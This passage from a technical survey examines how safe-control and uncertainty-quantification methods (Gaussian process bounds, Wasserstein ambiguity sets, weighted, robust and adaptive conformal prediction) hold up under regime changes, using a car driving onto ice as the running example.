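Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, agree that guessing B is unrealistic but object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate, so they estimate the norm from data. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and uses the scenario approach to pick a value near the top of the range of their norms. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. The method also tuned a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

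The guarantee assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a prior belief about the function. With their settings, the proven probability of staying safe is only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is low for a machine that can injure someone.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reply in effect that a Lipschitz constant can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, though users must judge this case by case. That is a fair advantage where such knowledge exists. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) avoids B by assuming that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, which again replaces one unverified assumption with another. The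 problem remains open because the new bounds for safe MPC in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) still require B.

The theorem's guarantee can fail after a regime change even if B is right, because the theorem assumes one fixed function. Once the engineer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, neither σ(x) nor β depends on the measured outcomes. The band therefore narrows as data accumulate, even if the new data contradict the old.

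Suppose a Gaussian process learns, for one braking situation, how much more the gap shrinks than the car's model predicts. The true value is 0 without the trailer and 0.8 m with it. After 25 measurements without the trailer and 25 with it, the Gaussian process's mean is 0.4 m. With the usual noise of 0.2 m, a prior variance of 1 m², B = 2 and δ = 1%, the band is 0.4 ± 0.17 m, which contains neither true value.

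LoSBO has a similar weakness. Its list of safe settings only grows, so a setting it certified on a dry road stays on the list after the road freezes.

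## Choosing the radius of an ambiguity set when the distribution drifts

A controller with an ambiguity set plans for the worst distribution in the set, so it can stay safe after a regime change if the set already contains the new distribution. If an engineer builds the set from errors a car recorded on dry roads, the radius is the engineer's estimate of how far the true distribution could be from the distribution of those errors. The radius has to allow for the limited number of errors and for changes in the road since the car recorded them.

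### Moments, divergences and transport distances

*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity sets by whether they limit a distribution's moments, its divergence from a central distribution, or the cost of moving probability mass between the two.

A moment set that requires a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.2 m excludes the errors on the icy road but includes a distribution in which every error is exactly 0.2 m in size.

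A divergence set limits how much probabilities may change relative to a central distribution P. The best-known measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = ∫ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) dx,

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. It isn't symmetric. The icy distribution has a divergence of 0.81 from the dry one, but the dry one has a divergence of only 0.32 from the icy one. With a radius of 0.5, a set centred on ice includes the dry road, while a set centred on the dry road excludes ice. The divergence is infinite if Q allows a value that P rules out. This is a serious drawback when the centre is a list of recorded errors, because every distribution in the set then uses only those values. If the largest recorded error is 0.53 m, the controller never plans for a larger one.

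A Wasserstein set can include errors that the car has never recorded. The p-Wasserstein distance is

Wₚ(P, Q) = (min E|X − Y|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where X follows P, Y follows Q, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing them. For p = 1 this is a plain average of the distances moved. The cheapest way to turn the dry-road errors into icy ones is to double each of them, which moves the mass by the average size of a dry-road error, 0.16 m. A ball of radius 0.1 m around the dry-road distribution therefore excludes ice. It does include some much stranger distributions, such as one in which 5% of the errors grow by 2 m, because 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

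### A radius from the sample size

Designers usually centre the ball on the N recorded outcomes and give each a probability of 1/N. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, sets out the standard bound for p = 1, which comes from Fournier and Guillin (2015). If the outcomes are independent and very large ones are sufficiently rare, then for ε up to 1,

Pr(W₁(P, P̂) ≥ ε) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N εᵏ), with k = max(m, 2),

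where P is the true distribution, P̂ the recorded one, m the number of dimensions, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted failure probability β gives the radius

ε = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/k).

Halving this radius takes four times as much data when the outcome is a single error. If the car plans ten seconds ahead and treats the ten errors as one outcome, the dimension m is 10, and halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. Recorded outcomes in ten dimensions are far apart, so even the best transport plan has to move mass a long way to cover the regions between them.

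The formula is also loose because its constants must work for every distribution with similar tails, whatever the recorded data look like. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, add that designers rarely know the constants, so they usually choose the radius by cross-validation. They compute decisions for several radii from one part of the data and keep the radius whose decisions perform best on the rest. Cross-validation does not establish a probability that the ball contains the true distribution, and it favours the radius that suited the old regime.

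More data from the old regime can even make the ball less likely to include the new distribution. The distribution of 99 dry-road errors typically lies about 0.026 m from the true dry-road distribution, so a radius of 0.1 m is already generous. With 9,900 errors, the typical distance falls to 0.003 m. That would justify a much smaller ball, and the error distribution on ice would lie even further outside it.

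### Containment, certificates and regret

"Calibrated" can mean any of three things when applied to an ambiguity set. Let h(x, ξ) be the loss from decision x when the error is ξ, and let x̂ be the decision that minimises the largest average loss over the distributions in the ball.

1. Containment: the true distribution P lies in the ball.
2. A valid certificate: the real average cost of x̂ under P is no higher than the worst-case cost that the controller computed.
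3. Low regret: the real average cost of x̂ is close to that of the best decision for P.

If the ball contains P, the certificate is valid, because the controller took the worst case over a set that includes P. But a certificate can also be valid when P lies outside the ball. Suppose the ball has radius 0.1 m around the dry-road distribution, and the cost is the distance by which the gap falls short of its prediction, or zero if it doesn't. This cost averages 0.08 m on the dry road. It changes by at most 1 m for each metre of change in the error, so moving the errors by 0.1 m on average adds at most 0.1 m, and the certificate is 0.18 m. The average cost on ice is 0.16 m, so the certificate is valid even though the icy distribution lies outside the ball. If the cost is instead the absolute error, the certificate is 0.26 m and the average on ice is 0.32 m, so the certificate fails.

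Guo proves that the smallest radius for a valid certificate is never larger than the smallest radius for containment. Any reduction in radius applies to one cost function and one set of possible decisions, so a designer who changes either has to check the certificate again.

Containment also limits regret. If the cost changes by at most L per unit of error, regret is at most 2Lε, where ε is the radius. For the car, with L = 1 and a radius of 0.1 m, this bound is 0.2 m. That is more than the average shortfall on ice, so the bound is too weak to show that a decision is good.

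Each claim needs a different test. An engineer can test containment only in simulation, where the true distribution is known. With real data, the engineer can at best compare the ball with a later block of outcomes. To test the certificate, the engineer compares the computed cost with the average cost over many new outcomes. Measuring regret also requires the true distribution, though real data can show which of several methods has the lowest cost.

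In 4,000 test cases with simulated investment portfolios, Guo found that balls whose radius came from resampling the data never contained the true distribution, but the certificate was valid every time. The containment rate is less certain than the certificate result because Guo measured containment with an approximate distance, which differed from the exact one by 25% on average in a small check.

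### Weighting outdated data

Keehan and colleagues extend the radius calculation to data from a drifting distribution. They assume a known limit θ(a) on the Wasserstein distance between the distribution a steps ago and the next one. In the simplest case the distribution moves by at most r per step, so θ(a) = ra. The ball is centred on the weighted empirical distribution of the recorded errors, where the error from a steps ago has weight w(a) and the weights add up to 1.

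The weights have two effects. They determine the effective sample size,

N_eff = 1/Σ w(a)²,

which is the number of equally weighted errors that would give about the same sampling noise. For p = 1 they also determine the drift term,

D = Σ w(a) θ(a),

which is the average distance by which the weighted data may be out of date. For a radius ε that is large enough, the probability that the ball misses the next distribution is at most

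exp(−c N_eff (ε − D)²),

where c is a constant. Drift uses up part of the radius, and only the rest is available for sampling noise. Giving old errors more weight raises N_eff but also raises D.

Suppose the radius is 0.1 m and rain is making the road wetter, so that the error distribution moves by at most 1 mm per second. The table compares four ways of weighting the past errors. The higher the value in the last column, the lower the limit on the probability of a miss.

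| Weights | N_eff | D (m) | N_eff × (ε − D)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, last 10 errors | 10 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| Equal, last 66 errors | 66 | 0.034 | 0.29 |
| Equal, last 99 errors | 99 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Triangular | 75 | 0.034 | 0.33 |

The best equal weighting uses the 66 most recent errors. Triangular weights, which fall linearly to zero at an age of ε/r = 100 seconds, do better, and Keehan and colleagues prove that they are optimal for p = 1 and steady drift. They have the same drift term as the 66-second window but a larger effective sample, because they keep some information from older errors. For a range of other drift patterns and values of p, well-tuned triangular weights reach at least 98% of the best possible value. In these cases they never do worse than a window or exponential smoothing, which shrinks the weights by a constant factor with each step into the past.

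The radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate only if the distribution doesn't drift, because under drift even a perfect record of the past leaves the next step uncertain. For moderate drift, the radius the theory requires grows roughly with the cube root of the drift rate. If the rain made the distribution move eight times as fast, the car would need a radius about twice as large and would use about a quarter as many past errors.

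An alternative is to draw a ball around each past observation, with a larger radius for older ones, and use only the distributions that lie in every ball. Keehan and colleagues show that this works poorly when there is only one observation at each time. Each ball needs a large radius because its centre is a single data point, and further observations don't reduce that radius. Even if every observation is identical and nothing drifts, the intersection doesn't shrink to the true distribution.

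They compared the methods on a newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Each unit of unmet demand cost between 3 and 9, and each unsold unit cost 1. Demand came from 1,000 simulated customers whose preferences followed a random walk. They gave each method 100 past observations and chose its settings based on the cost of the last 30 orders.

Across 3,000 simulations, weighting all data equally with no ambiguity set had the lowest cost when there was little drift. The weighted ball did best when drift was moderate or higher. With ten items, its expected cost was about 11% below that of exponential smoothing at a medium drift rate and 15% below at a high one. Triangular weights performed as well as the optimal ones to within the standard error. The methods tuned the radius and drift limit on past costs, so these results concern the cost of decisions, not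 containment. The smoothing method had no ambiguity set, so its higher cost reflects differences in both the weights and the radius.

### A jump beyond the drift limit

When the car in the rain example drives onto ice, the error distribution moves by 0.16 m in one second, 160 times the assumed limit, so the probability guarantee no longer applies. Icy errors gradually replace dry ones in the ball's centre, but ten seconds after the jump the icy errors have only 19% of the triangular weight. If the errors from each surface match their distribution exactly, the ball excludes the icy distribution until the car has recorded 21 errors on ice. With equal weights, the ball takes 25 seconds to include the icy distribution if it uses the last 66 errors, and 37 seconds if it uses the last 99.

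The designer could allow for a jump at any time by setting every θ(a) to at least 0.16 m. The radius would then never fall below 0.16 m, and the car would drive on dry roads as though they might be icy. If the limit is the same at every age, the optimal weights are also equal, because all past errors then count as equally outdated. The ball's centre would therefore adapt more slowly after a real jump. A better profile would treat only the errors from before the jump as outdated, but it would require knowing when the jump happened.

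Keehan and colleagues argue that assuming a known drift limit isn't restrictive in practice, because users can tune it on the results of past decisions. That is reasonable for steady drift, as in their newsvendor simulations. But a limit tuned on weeks of driving on dry roads would reflect the slow changes in those conditions and wouldn't account for a sudden change to ice.

### Learned centres and radii

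Machine learning could in principle supply both the centre and the radius. In Guo's method, one model predicts the distribution and a second predicts the radius, which is the distance from that prediction to the true distribution. A conformal step then subtracts the predicted radius from the actual distance on separate calibration tasks and adds a high quantile of these differences to later predicted radii. Training and calibration both need the actual distance, so the method requires either simulated tasks or an observable substitute for the distance.

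The first test used 25,000 newsvendor tasks with five kinds of demand and a target of 95% containment. The bootstrap in the table sets the radius by resampling the recorded data, and the other three methods use the same learned centre.

| Centre and radius | Containment | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data, bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Learned, uncorrected | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
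| Learned, conformal | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned, fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The learned methods contained the true distribution more often, but their regret was almost twice as high. In this problem the radius adds the same amount to the worst-case cost of every order, so it does not change which order is cheapest. The higher regret therefore comes entirely from the learned centre. The conformal step added nothing because the uncorrected radius was already large enough. Containment with that step also ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand type and sample size, so the average overstated it for some of them.

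In the portfolio simulations, the conformal step raised approximate containment from 81% to 95% but did not detectably improve regret. Guo also found that replacing a predicted distribution with a finite list of scenarios added error. With the radius held fixed, containment in the newsvendor tasks was 87.5% when the list was as long as the training sample and 94.2% when it was ten times as long.

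An ambiguity set with a learned centre did worst when conditions changed. Guo compared a set centred on the distribution a neural network predicts for the current situation with one centred on all the recorded data, regardless of situation. Both used a conformal radius with a 95% target, and each condition had 1,000 test tasks.

| Condition | Recorded data | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Situations within the training range | 95.3% | 94.7% |
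| Below the training range | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Above the training range | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Model assumptions deliberately wrong | 68.9% | 19.4% |

The network also had higher regret overall. Its radius was smaller, which would have looked like an advantage to anyone who checked it only within the training range. These rates again use an approximate distance, but the two methods differ much more in the last two conditions than within the training range.

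In another simulation of 1,500 steps with an abrupt shift, a ball with a fixed conformal radius contained the true distribution at 59% of steps and never recovered. A ball whose radius adapted to recent misses contained it at 95% of steps and recovered after 123 steps. Giving recent data more weight when setting the radius achieved about the same coverage, but recovery took 292 steps. With one prediction per second, even the faster method would take about two minutes to recover on ice. These recovery times are rough because the simulation covers only one sequence.

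For real financial data, Guo had 12 calibration periods, but a 95% target needs at least 19, so the corrected radius was infinite. A different safety margin raised containment of later returns from 77% to 94% for portfolios of American industries. These portfolios were split almost equally among the industries, and their returns were statistically indistinguishable from those of competing methods.

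### Systems that change in a known way

Some changes in a distribution follow from the system's own dynamics, and a designer who knows the dynamics can account for them. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2021), in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, consider a system whose state evolves as

ξ(t + 1) = A(t) ξ(t) + G(t) w(t),

where the matrices A and G are known but may change at every step, and the disturbance w has an unknown distribution. The engineer records N independent runs, for example from a fleet of identical cars, through sensors that are noisy and measure only part of the state. A radar might measure distance but not speed.

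An observer, an algorithm that combines the model with the measurements, estimates the full state in each run. The N estimates form the centre of the ball, and the radius has two parts. The sampling part allows for the finite number of runs and shrinks as N grows. The noise part allows for errors in the estimates and never falls below a positive minimum, however large N is, because each additional run has its own estimation errors. The two confidences multiply, so requiring 97.5% for each part gives about 95% overall. If the measurements contain enough information about the state, the noise part stays bounded over long periods.

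Time-varying matrices let the ball follow a change that the designer has modelled, such as a rocket losing mass as it burns fuel. They don't cover a change missing from the model, so if the road freezes and the observer keeps using the dry-road model, its estimates will have an error that neither part of the radius includes.

A jump linear system models sudden changes as random switches between a finite number of modes, such as dry and icy roads, each with its own linear dynamics. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *Data-driven distributionally robust control of partially observable jump linear systems*, assume that the dynamics of each mode are known but the switching probabilities are not. Their ambiguity sets therefore contain possible switching probabilities instead of error distributions. As the controller observes more switches, it updates the sets and can plan less cautiously.

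The method must first identify which mode was active. It lists all mode sequences that could have produced the recent measurements and lengthens its observation window until the sequences agree on at least one switch. This may identify a past switch while leaving the present mode uncertain. The method also assumes noise-free measurements, which a real car doesn't provide.

Confidence limits on switching probabilities are reliable only if those probabilities stay constant. If a car has gone from dry road to ice in 2 of 1,000 dry seconds, a standard 95% upper limit on the chance of a switch is about 0.6% per second. After 20 switches in 10,000 dry seconds, the limit falls to about 0.3%. If winter then raises the true chance to 1%, both limits are too low, and the one from the larger dataset is further off. A surface missing from the list of modes, such as gravel, has no switching probability.

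### The price of robustness

A larger ball covers more possible changes but makes the controller more cautious even when nothing has changed. Martin and Belgioioso calculate a limit on this cost for linear-quadratic control, in which the dynamics are linear and the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. They compare a controller designed for the worst distribution in a 2-Wasserstein ball with an ideal one designed for the true distribution. If the ball contains the true distribution, then

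J_robust ≤ J_ideal × (1 + 2ε(2b + ε)/s²),

where both costs J are averages under the true distribution, b² is the largest eigenvalue of the recorded covariance matrix, and s² is the smallest eigenvalue of the true one. The proof relies on the fact that the average of a quadratic cost depends only on the covariance when the disturbances have mean zero.

The limit on the robust controller's extra cost grows linearly for small radii and quadratically for large ones. For a single disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the robust controller's cost exceeds the ideal controller's by at most 21% with a radius of 0.01 m and 113% with a radius of 0.05 m. The smallest radius that includes ice under this version of the distance is 0.2 m, where the limit is 600%. The actual cost may be far lower, so the limit doesn't show that including ice would raise the cost too much.

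Martin and Belgioioso tested the result on a small unstable system over five steps, with between 50 and 50,000 recorded samples. With 50 or 100 samples, increasing the radius from nearly zero initially reduced the real cost, because it stopped the controller from relying on accidental patterns in the data. With many samples, a larger radius only raised the cost. The limit often held even when the true distribution lay outside the ball, so good performance, like a valid certificate, doesn't require the ball to contain the true distribution.

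All the samples in this test came from the regime where the controller then operated. For a car that may meet ice, the best radius on the dry road can be close to zero when data are plentiful, but protection against ice requires a large one. The result also concerns an average cost with no limit on the state, so a designer can't use it to calculate how much extra distance the car needs to keep the gap above 2 m.

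## Recalibrating for a known or bounded shift

Errors recorded before a regime change can still give valid intervals afterward if the engineer knows enough about the change. The easiest case is a change in the inputs alone, because the engineer can observe new inputs without waiting for outcomes.

### Weighting old errors by their inputs

Suppose the car's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m in town and 0.3 m on the motorway, and 10% of its past driving was on the motorway. A 90% interval for this mixture has a half-width of 0.35 m. If the car now spends half its time on the motorway, coverage falls to 83%.

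Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct such intervals with weighted conformal prediction, in which an old error counts for more if its input is more common in the new regime. The method has four steps:

1. For each old input x, estimate the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how much likelier x is in the new regime than in the old one. Here it is 50%/10% = 5 for the motorway and 50%/90% ≈ 0.56 for town.
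2. Give each old error the weight of its input. Give the new case its own weight too, and treat its unknown error as infinite.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Go through the errors from smallest to largest, adding up their weights, and stop when the sum reaches 1 − α. The error at that point is the half-width.

With 90 old errors from town and nine from the motorway, the nine now carry almost half the weight. The resulting half-width is about 0.42 m, which restores 90% coverage on average over the new mixture. Coverage is about 96% in town and 84% on the motorway.

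The likelihood ratio only needs to be correct up to a constant factor, and the engineer can estimate it without outcome data by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If p(x) is the classifier's probability that x is new, then p(x)/(1 − p(x)) can serve as the weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they drew test cases deliberately favouring certain inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of these cases on average. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the exact weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. When a random forest estimated the weights, some intervals were much longer. In about 2% of cases, the forest gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which would have made the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99.

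Coverage also varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift, because a few heavily weighted errors largely determined each interval. The effective sample size measures this loss of information, as it did for weighted ambiguity sets. For weights that don't add up to 1, it is

n_eff = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

For the car, the effective sample size n_eff is 95²/253 ≈ 36, so the 99 weighted errors are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones. Tibshirani and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, but it worked well in their test. Unweighted intervals calibrated on only n_eff errors, and tested without a shift, had almost the same spread of coverage as the weighted intervals.

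The interval becomes infinite when the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α:

w(x_new) / (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x_new)) > α.

On the motorway this share is 5/(95 + 5) = 5%, so a 90% interval is finite but a 99% interval is infinite. In town the share is 0.6%, so both intervals are finite. This condition explains why weighted conformal prediction so often gave infinite intervals in the engineering benchmark.

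The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) raises the nominal level so that a single calibration set gives the required coverage with high probability. It also shows that a guarantee based on the largest likelihood ratio can be too pessimistic. In its example, the ratio is about 21 for a few rare inputs and 0.99 for the rest. Such a guarantee is calculated as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter.

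### Why weighting doesn't help on ice

Without a road thermometer, the car measures the same gaps and speeds on ice as on the dry road. Every weight is therefore 1, so the half-width stays at 0.33 m and coverage at 59%. The effective sample size also stays at 99, so the engineer can't tell from the calculation that coverage is low.

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in both regimes, but ice changes that dependence. Angelopoulos and colleagues use similar weights for label shift, in which some outcomes become more common but each outcome still comes with the same distribution of inputs. Ice isn't a label shift either. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) repeat Michael Jordan's argument that pure input shifts are no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially when unmeasured factors affect the outcome.

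Even with a thermometer, the car would need errors recorded earlier on freezing roads. Without them, no old error resembles the new cases, so the interval is infinite.

### Weighting recent errors

Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, weight errors without estimating a likelihood ratio. The engineer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each old error in advance, usually based on its age, and gives the new case a weight of 1. The remaining steps are the same. If w̃ᵢ is the weight of error i after division by the total, the loss of coverage is at most

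Σ w̃ᵢ × TV(R, Rⁱ),

where R is the list of all errors, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the list after the new case and case i have swapped places. The bound needs no assumption about the data, but it is informative only when it is small. For independent cases with equal weights, it gives the limit stated earlier for errors from several regimes.

A common choice is to give an error from *a* steps ago the weight λᵃ, with λ slightly below 1. If the errors are independent and their distribution moves by at most d per step in total variation, the loss of coverage is at most 2d/(1 − λ). If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago and has been constant since, the loss is at most λᵏ. Both bounds shrink as λ falls, because outdated errors then bias the interval less.

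A low λ also makes the interval noisier. With a long record, the effective sample size is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) and the new case's share of the weight is 1 − λ. The table shows the consequences for a car that has been on ice for 30 seconds.

| λ | Effective sample size | Share of old errors' weight that comes from ice | Interval is finite at nominal levels below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 39 | 79% | 95% |
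| 0.99 | 199 | 26% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 3% | 99.9% |

A 99% interval needs λ above 0.99, and the icy errors then take at least 69 seconds to outweigh the dry ones, so strict safety limits force the car to adapt slowly. Barber and colleagues point out that the bound is also less reassuring at high nominal levels, because the coverage loss adds to α, the nominal miss rate. A loss of 5 points multiplies the miss rate by 1.5 at the 90% level and by six at the 99% level.

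One test of λ = 0.99 used simulated data with two abrupt changes in 2,000 steps and a version of conformal prediction that refits the model for each new case. Unweighted 90% intervals covered 83.5% of outcomes. Weighting the errors raised coverage to 88.4% and made the intervals 14% wider. When the model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage reached 90.6% and the intervals were 31% narrower than the unweighted ones. For electricity transfers between two Australian states, coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0% with weighted errors, and to 89.3% when the model was weighted too. On simulated data without any change, weighting the errors widened the intervals by only 2%.

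### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Robust conformal prediction needs no errors from the new regime, only a limit on how far the error distribution can move. It sets the interval wide enough for every distribution within that limit. Cauchois and colleagues measure the change with an f-divergence,

D(Q‖P) = ∫ f(q(x)/p(x)) p(x) dx,

where p and q are the old and new densities. The function f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and ½|t − 1| gives total variation.

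They prove that for many such divergences the worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile of the old errors at a higher level. Only hits and misses matter for coverage, so the problem reduces to two probabilities. If an interval covers a share β of the old errors, its lowest possible coverage within radius r is

g(β) = the smallest z for which β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ r.

The engineer finds the β for which g(β) = 1 − α and uses the β-quantile of the old errors instead of the 90% quantile.

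Their proof does not cover total variation, but the formula for it is simple. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), a paper on predicting during operation whether a system will violate its requirements, gives it as g(β) = max(0, β − r). The total-variation distance between the dry and icy roads is 0.32, so the car would need the quantile at level 0.90 + 0.32 = 1.22. Quantile levels cannot exceed 1, so the only safe interval is the whole real line.

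Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use two limits instead of one. A share ρ of the errors may move anywhere, and all the others may move by at most ε. The worst-case half-width is then

(quantile of the old errors at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε.

Setting ε to zero recovers total variation. The table applies each distance to the car, using a set that is just large enough, or almost large enough, to include the icy distribution. The correct half-width on ice is 0.66 m.

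| Distance | Change from dry road to ice | Level needed | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.32 | 122% | infinite |
| Chi-squared divergence | infinite | none is enough | infinite |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.81 | 99.9988% | 0.88 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | ρ = 4%, ε = 0.3 m | 94%, then add 0.3 m | 0.68 m |

Total variation limits how many errors change but not by how much, so the set it defines includes distributions in which 32% of the errors are a kilometre long. The Kullback–Leibler divergence rules these out by penalising large increases in the probability of rare errors. But its interval depends on an extreme quantile of the dry-road errors, and estimating it takes about 82,000 errors, or 23 hours of driving. The chi-squared divergence penalises the same increases so heavily that no finite radius includes ice. With the Lévy–Prokhorov limits, a few dozen dry-road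 errors are enough to estimate the quantile needed.

Like a Wasserstein set, the Lévy–Prokhorov set includes errors that were impossible in the old regime, but the engineer has to choose two numbers. A value of ε that suits small sensor changes, such as 0.05 m, would be far too small for ice.

The limits in the table depend on knowing the icy distribution, and an engineer who knew it could use 0.66 m directly. Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating the radius from the old data. They search for regions of the input space that have poor coverage and contain at least a chosen share of the cases, then pick a radius large enough to restore coverage there. They call this method heuristic. For the car, the search might show that errors are larger in bends, and the radius would then protect against a route with more bends. But the method can't show how large errors will be on a surface missing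 from the data.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats a change in the inputs separately from a change in how outcomes depend on them, rather than using a single radius for both, to make the prediction sets smaller. This makes sense for the car, which can measure a move to the motorway and needs a guess only for the road surface.

### Generating errors for a shifted environment

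A robust interval can be narrower if its calibration errors resemble those of the new regime. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) generate such errors with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn random noise into realistic samples. They assume that the environment depends on something the planner can observe, such as traffic density.

At each step the planner measures this quantity, and the diffusion model generates prediction errors to match it. The planner takes a quantile of these errors and adds a correction for the difference between generated and real errors. It passes the resulting regions to an MPC, which keeps the vehicle clear of them. Each trajectory's score is its largest scaled error over all times, forecast steps and obstacles. The safety guarantee holds if the correction is large enough and the optimisation has a solution at every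 step.

Rahaman and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. They created ten environments in which the obstacles' destinations lay progressively further to the side, and the planner used the obstacles' average sideways speed to tell the environments apart. They trained the diffusion model on data from five environments and tested it on the other five. Four of those five lay between environments used in training, so the test provides little evidence about extrapolation.

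They compared four planners with a 90% target:

| Calibration errors | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | none | frequent safety violations without replanning |
| Generated | none | some violations without replanning |
| Generated | estimated from test data | target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten |
| Generated | calculated from a formula | target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten |

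Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate doesn't show that the regions are calibrated. Violations occurred when the generated errors were left uncorrected, so realistic samples alone were not enough.

The formula in the last row limits an average distance between generated and real errors, but the correction uses the largest distance that any error moves. A limit on the average doesn't by itself limit the largest distance, so the good coverage reported in that row is better evidence than the formula.

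Solving the MPC problem took about 42 milliseconds per step. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, which were enough for the 90% target, the total computation time stayed below half a second. That is fast enough for a car that plans once a second, but the simulated vehicle moved in steps of an eighth of a second.

Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the shift can't be determined without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few trajectories in the new environment or, if there are none, from similar environments. The car on ice could use their method only if it had a sensor that responded to ice and a record of some earlier errors on icy roads.

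### Limits without outcomes from the new regime

Any method that uses only gaps, speeds and dry-road errors must return the same interval on ice as on a dry road for the same gaps and speeds. That interval is either too narrow for ice or too wide for the dry road.

Aolaritei and colleagues show that the lowest coverage of an interval with half-width h over their set is F(h − ε) − ρ, where F(x) is the share of old errors no larger than x. Since F never exceeds 1, coverage can fall to 1 − ρ however large h is. If ρ is greater than α, no finite interval guarantees 1 − α coverage. For example, if an engineer can't rule out that more than 10% of errors will become arbitrarily large, no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

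An engineer who doesn't know how the inputs will change faces a similar limit, even if nothing else can change. To keep 90% coverage for every possible mixture of inputs, a method needs 90% coverage at each input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) that any method guaranteeing this for all data distributions must give intervals of infinite expected length at any input with zero probability of recurring exactly. Exact gaps and speeds are inputs of this kind.

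The car does not need such guarantees once it has enough outcomes from the new regime. It observes one error per second, and nine errors from ice are enough for a finite 90% interval, provided the car knows when the ice began.

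## Recalibrating online from recent errors

When a car drives onto ice, its controller can rarely detect when the ice began, so it can't simply discard the errors it recorded on dry road. But it can check every second whether the last interval contained the actual gap. Online recalibration uses these checks to widen or narrow the next interval, and it needs no model of how the road has changed.

### Adaptive conformal inference

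Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, leave the target miss rate α fixed and let a second number, the working level α(t), set the width of the interval. The half-width at time t is the (1 − α(t))-quantile of the stored scores. After each outcome the working level moves:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the outcome lay outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a covered outcome raises the working level by 0.001 and a miss lowers it by 0.009, which widens the next interval. The movements cancel when one outcome in ten is a miss. A working level of 0 or less gives an infinite interval, and one above 1 gives an empty interval.

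The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The working level can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Each update moves it by less than γ, and once it is below 0 the infinite interval can't miss, so the next update raises it. Above 1 the empty interval always misses, so the next update lowers it. Summing the first T updates gives

α(T + 1) − α(1) = γ(αT − number of misses).

The left side is at most max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ in size, so dividing by γT yields

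|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT).

The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so the limit holds through any regime change. But it applies to an average over time, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one. For the car with γ = 0.01, the limit is 91/T, so the miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 10% only after 9,100 seconds, or about two and a half hours.

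Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ = 0.005 and scores from the last 1,250 trading days. They plotted coverage over two-year windows for four stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. Adaptive coverage stayed within the range that independent misses would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage could still be poor for weeks without showing up in a two-year average.

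### What the move onto ice costs

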